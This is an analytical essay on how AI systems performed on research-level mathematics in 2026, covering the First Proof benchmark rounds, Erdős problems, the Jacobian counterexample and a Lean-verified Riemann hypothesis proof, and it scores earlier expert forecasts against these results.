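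The way the problems were selected affects how to read these scores. Before the test, the contributors tried their problems on several strong public models, with 30 minutes for each attempt, and the models solved none of the ten that made the final list. Models might do better on a mathematician's everyday lemmas, which haven't been filtered this way. The organizers also chose only problems that people had already solved, so the human score was ten out of ten before the test began. This makes the Nature headline about humans outperforming AI true by construction.

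The individual answers varied widely. One system solved a question about random heat flow that had taken the human authors four to five weeks. Its approach differed from theirs and impressed the referees. No system made real progress on a geometry question that had taken Larry Guth of MIT about two weeks of part-time work.

Richard Schwartz of Brown University posed a variant of his own theorem about paper Möbius bands, which had taken him about four years to prove. He wrote in advance that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three systems solved it correctly, all by adapting his published proof. Two of them even reused his labels without citing his paper.

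Another question concerns a set of weights that add up to 1. If each weight is kept independently with probability *p*, the total kept is *p* on average. The problem is to find the values of *p* for which the chance of keeping at least that much is never below *p*, whatever the weights. The human authors proved that this holds for values below about 10⁻⁴⁶ by spotting a link to an old conjecture about sums. They considered this link the main point, but ProofCouncil missed it. It proved the claim for 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on and for a second family of fractions, and showed that the claim fails everywhere else between 1/3 and 1. The referees passed this partial answer and judged its mathematics novel.

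### The third round, October 2026

The third round used ten new questions with human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems, including one built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Referees could now give negative marks, so submitting a wrong proof could score worse than submitting nothing. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports all five systems' scores.

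| System | Main model | Correct, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra with a single prompt | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with 5 questions declined |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 |

Every question had at least one correct answer. In its press release, First Proof (2026) reported that all ten questions cost $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for the plain model, down from about $3,200 and $117 in June. It also reported that each score was two higher than in June, which implies June scores of seven for ProofCouncil and five for the plain model, instead of six and four. Question 6 of the June round probably accounts for the difference, because a fault kept ProofCouncil from answering it and the developers left it out of their comparison.

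The questions and the marking changed between rounds, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the same harness and the same company's plain model both improved. Easier questions are unlikely to explain the improvement, because the organizers allowed longer proofs each time, though proof length is only a rough guide to difficulty.

### What the method can and cannot measure

A good score on First Proof is better evidence for the research tool that Gowers predicted than a good score on Olympiad problems, because Olympiad problems are written to test people, while somebody needed the answers to First Proof's questions. First Proof also provides better evidence than companies' announcements of solved problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom repeat Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not," and that the costs, the human guidance and the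 overlap with earlier literature often remain unclear. Since June, First Proof has published every failure along with the costs and the logs, and nobody has helped the models. Overlap with earlier literature is harder to eliminate, as Schwartz's question showed.

Ten questions is a small sample, and each one moves a score by ten percentage points. The first-round prompts also included the information that an answer existed, and the organizers selected only questions with short proofs. A researcher with a plausible lemma may not know whether it is true or whether a proof would fit in 12 pages.

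The models didn't have to find the questions. Abouzaid and Blumberg's group stressed that identifying the lemmas as crucial steps in larger works took significant effort. In *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026), Williams gives the example of a geologist asking for the average color of a rock on Earth, which is a question but probably not an interesting one. The organizers wrote in June that they had no concrete proposal for testing whether an AI system can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. High scores on First Proof are therefore little evidence against Hairer's remark about new concepts. Kolda expects that mathematicians will still decide what to ask even if the models' present faults disappear.

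The scores also don't measure the work of checking the proofs. The proofs are in ordinary language, so no proof assistant can certify them as they stand. One of Aletheia's two answers to question 7 in the first round was valid, but the other contained a "highly concealed, fatal error," according to *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026). Abouzaid told Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* that a main finding of the second round was "how hard it is to check these solutions." The referees noticed that the models spelled out routine steps but gave little detail on difficult ones. Hairer had made the same complaint to Roberts in February.

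Better scores reduce the burden of checking proofs but don't eliminate it. A mathematician who gets ten confidently stated proofs from GPT-6 Astra, seven of them right, still has to read all ten. It would help if models declined questions they couldn't answer correctly, but Siege declined half the questions and got only three of the other five right.

### "Struggle," eight months later

According to the subheading on Roberts's February interview, language models "struggle to solve research-level math questions." First Proof had claimed only that the best publicly available systems struggled with many of its questions when given one attempt, and it predicted better answers with further prompting. Two correct answers out of ten support the claim about single attempts. Within a week, OpenAI's unreleased model had made the subheading's broader claim doubtful.

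By October the narrower claim was also out of date, since a public model with a single prompt answered seven of ten. According to the subheading, it also takes a human to assess how poorly the models perform. The October test still needed thirty human assessors, but by then the models were mostly performing well. Six days before those results, Roberts reported in The New York Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) on an AI-generated proof that one mathematician thought would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal." Hairer had already changed his tone by June, when he told Johnson that "of course, everybody's impressed," though he still found the proofs laborious to verify.

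## Evidence from open problems solved by AI

First Proof used questions whose answers its organizers already knew, so solving an open problem is a stronger test of whether AI can do research. The test is stronger still when generations of experts have failed to solve the problem than when few people have tried. In 2026, AI systems began with obscure problems and had reached the most famous one by November.

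### From minor Erdős problems to the unit distance conjecture

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began listing them on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how two friends, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, started giving batches of them to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. On Christmas morning Barreto announced that the model had solved Problem 333 by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. By January 4 the pair had a solution to Problem 728, a question about divisibility, and nobody could find an earlier one.

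They contributed mostly by managing the model. It made little progress if they told it a problem was open, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was. Price gave each attempt to a fresh chatbot to criticize, and repeated this until the solution looked workable. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to check the final proofs, so Barreto helped him find mathematicians who could.

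In May, a Google DeepMind team reported that an agent had solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it tried, or less than 3 percent, without human help and at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

On May 20 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a much better-known conjecture of Erdős, from 1946. It concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a well-chosen square grid gives somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than the grid, so the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements that do much better by using algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to this problem before.

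OpenAI published comments by nine mathematicians with the proof. Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the Annals of Mathematics, one of the field's most selective journals, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation." Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto called it "a really impressive piece of work." In July, on the day he received the Fields Medal, Tsimerman announced he was leaving for a job at OpenAI. People checked the proof, whose central idea came from the model, and the nine wrote a streamlined version. Within weeks, other mathematicians had substantially improved the result. Bloom and three others then used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

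### The Jacobian counterexample

On July 19 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample, found by an AI model, to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about rules that move every point (*x*, *y*, *z*) of space to a new point whose coordinates are calculated from the old ones using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. At each point, a number called the Jacobian determinant measures how much the rule stretches volume nearby, and is negative if the rule also produces a mirror image. Wherever this number isn't zero, the rule can be reversed over a small enough region. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the rule can be reversed across all of space, so two different points can never land in the same place.

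The rule that Alpöge published gives these new coordinates:

- First: (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- Second: *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- Third: 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Working out the determinant takes about a page of algebra, in which every term containing *x*, *y* or *z* cancels and leaves −2. The rule therefore satisfies the condition. But it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0):

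| Starting point | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 + 0 = −1/4 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

Nobody can reverse a rule that sends three points to one, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions. It is false in higher dimensions too, because one can add coordinates that the rule leaves unchanged. The example doesn't settle the two-dimensional case.

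Anyone can check all this by hand without learning why it works, though one part has an explanation. Changing the signs of both *x* and *y* leaves *xy* and *y*² unchanged, so the first new coordinate stays the same and the other two only change sign. Changing the sign of zero does nothing, so if the second point in the table lands on (−1/4, 0, 0), the third must land there too. The calculation gives no similar reason for the constant determinant, and it doesn't show how anyone would think of these polynomials.

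Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, had this in mind when he complained that AI gives the "how" without the "why." "It would be nice to be able to tell a story," he told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said in the same article that understanding a result means being able to regenerate it from the idea. A reader who forgot one coefficient of this rule would struggle to restore it. The same complaint would apply to a person who found these polynomials by a blind computer search.

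Mathew had suggested the problem to Alpöge, who had spent a decade using algorithms on similar questions. Humans may also have contributed indirectly. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a mathematician whose unfinished joint paper had been publicly online since January 2025 without his knowledge. The mathematician understood that the draft had since been fed to AI models. He also mentioned an AI-written paper on the Jacobian problem, which a later AI-written document compared with the draft. His statement doesn't establish that the counterexample came from the draft.

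### From August to the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI announced ten more results on August 1, including solutions to three Erdős problems. Quanta Magazine credits them to an unreleased model called Astra and does not mention any human help.

On September 8 the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems that carry a million dollars each. The problem is whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down after a finite time. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a rival proof, and released related results that week. Tao (2026) described those results as pushing through, with "significant AI input," an approach that two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, had developed. The two announcements started a dispute over credit. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) discusses the dispute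 and Buckmaster's comment that "this is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment."

In October OpenAI released several hundred results at once. *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026) counts 372 results in 719 files, while *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) gives 706. Most came from a single prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), so people contributed little to these beyond the question.

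The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. A known formula estimates how many primes there are below any number *x*, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of *x*. On November 20 Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved it, along with a generalization. Torres describes months of repeated work under expert guidance, and Alpöge says he supplied the starting ideas and the direction before Claude overtook him near the end. Anthropic described an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but produced a related new theorem.

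Alpöge released no readable proof, only about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day Lean's users certified it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was that statement, not a doctored one.
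- Several proof checkers, written separately and in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

On November 25 a group at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version passed the same kind of checks. By November 22, Rubinstein's attempt at a human-readable guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove.

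Within hours of Alpöge's proof, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft of a human proof by Alessandro Masullo, which Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, had been examining for months. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) described it as "all human, with no AI." Torres notes that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, an earlier proof by Masullo hadn't held up, and many number theorists were reserving judgment. Alpöge's is the only proof that anyone has verified.

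### Scoring the forecasts about research

Szegedy, the computer scientist who had moved his forecast to 2026, has a strong case. That year AI systems settled questions from 1859, 1939 and 1946 that the best mathematicians had failed to answer. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medalist, writes in *Care for a little more AI?* (2026) that frontier models are "far better than I am in many mathematical tasks," though his example is their encyclopedic knowledge.

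The best case against Szegedy is that spectacular successes don't measure general ability. On First Proof's October questions, all of which people had solved, the best system still missed one and a plain model missed three. And an expert steered Claude to the Riemann proof, so the achievement belongs to a pair. (DeepMind's 97 percent failure rate is weaker evidence than it looks, since humans had failed on all 353 of those problems.)

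As Roberts reported it, Szegedy forecast only that a machine would match the best humans at solving problems, not that it would work unsupervised or win in every field. On that wording he was right, with a few weeks left in the year. Someone who requires the machine to work alone could call the forecast undecided, but other forecasters missed by much more. According to Williams, the mathematician Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate predictions, gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

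Gowers, also a mathematician, was right that computers would become a useful tool. Najib Idrissi of Université Paris Cité, in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), describes asking models for references, code, counterexamples and proofs. He finds them useful but in need of "considerable supervision," so he has two or three other models attack a promising argument before he reads it critically himself. Gowers also said that computers had "quite a long way to go" before doing research. If he meant time, that looks wrong, because twenty-two months later he was praising an AI proof as worthy of the Annals. If he meant how much the systems still had to improve, he may have been right, and they improved quickly. He was right that computers would be useful tools before they could do research, but the gap was short.

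Silver, who was building such systems at DeepMind when he spoke to Roberts, hoped computers would prove theorems that humans can't. AI has now solved problems that humans hadn't, including the Riemann hypothesis, which people had tried to prove for 167 years. But if someone repairs Masullo's draft, it will show that a human could prove the hypothesis too, at almost the same time. Silver also described a program that learns without a human teacher, whereas Claude is a language model trained on human writing, and its proof draws on much of the number theory of the last fifty years.

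Wu, another computer scientist, wanted a machine that could prove a theorem by itself. The single-prompt results of October easily meet this low standard, and the solution to Problem 728 arguably met it in January.

The mathematician Geordie Williamson's five-year forecast runs until at least mid-2028, but the profound effects he predicted have already arrived. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying to solve them because "there is no point anymore." In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) finds the mood among mathematicians generally positive but still expects fundamental aspects of their daily work to change.

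In February, Hairer had seen no "genuinely new idea and/or concept" from a language model. The unit distance proof contains a new idea by any ordinary standard, since specialists hadn't thought of it before and have since used it elsewhere. A new concept is harder to find in the proof, because it applied existing tools. The Riemann proof could contain one, since Tao said in March that solving the problem would probably take a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. But in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he ranked the proof as the least "digested" of three results released that day, and people can't tell what is new in it until they understand it.

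Daniel Litt, the Toronto mathematician who commented on First Proof, gave a probability, unlike Szegedy, Gowers, Silver, Wu, Williamson and Hairer. In March 2025 he bet against AI producing papers at the level of the best mathematicians by 2030, giving it a 25 percent chance. He has since said he expects to lose. Losing wouldn't show that 25 percent was an unreasonable estimate, but anyone who had given a higher figure would deserve more credit, as in the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Gowers's verdict on the unit distance paper suggests that AI has come close to Litt's standard for a single result, with more than three years left in the bet.

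### The Leiden Declaration and the rest of mathematics

According to Roberts's June 2 article, the Leiden Declaration argues that solving already stated problems is only part of mathematics. It also objects that AI companies don't disclose their failures, their prompts or the cost of the computing.

The companies differ on disclosure. In May, DeepMind reported both its failures and its cost per problem, and Anthropic has described an unsuccessful attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. The complaint applies more to OpenAI's October release. Huiberts accuses the company of careless attribution and of posting work with "retraction-worthy errors." Torres also cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one, so a successful check in Lean doesn't establish that the written proof is correct.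 In *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, Huiberts argues that individual mathematicians also disclose too little. She wants a full methods section in place of a sentence naming the model and the lemmas it proved.

A defender of AI could answer the declaration's larger point by saying that AI systems now do far more than solve isolated problems. This reply has some merit. The unit distance proof gave mathematicians a technique they could reuse, and the Riemann proof appears to use the full power of the Langlands program, a large body of conjectures and theorems that connects number theory with other fields. The most interesting case is the theorem Claude produced earlier as a by-product, because nobody had asked for it.

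The reply fails on the choice of questions. Erdős, Keller and Riemann posed the famous ones, and people picked them for the models to work on. Buzzard told Roytburg in July that the results are "abysmal" when people try to get machines to ask questions, because the questions are boring, obviously true or obviously false. One theorem that came from a failed attempt at someone else's problem is weak evidence against him.

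In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman argues that mathematicians should ask what they want to make happen in mathematics. He thinks that asking what will happen to it makes them spectators.
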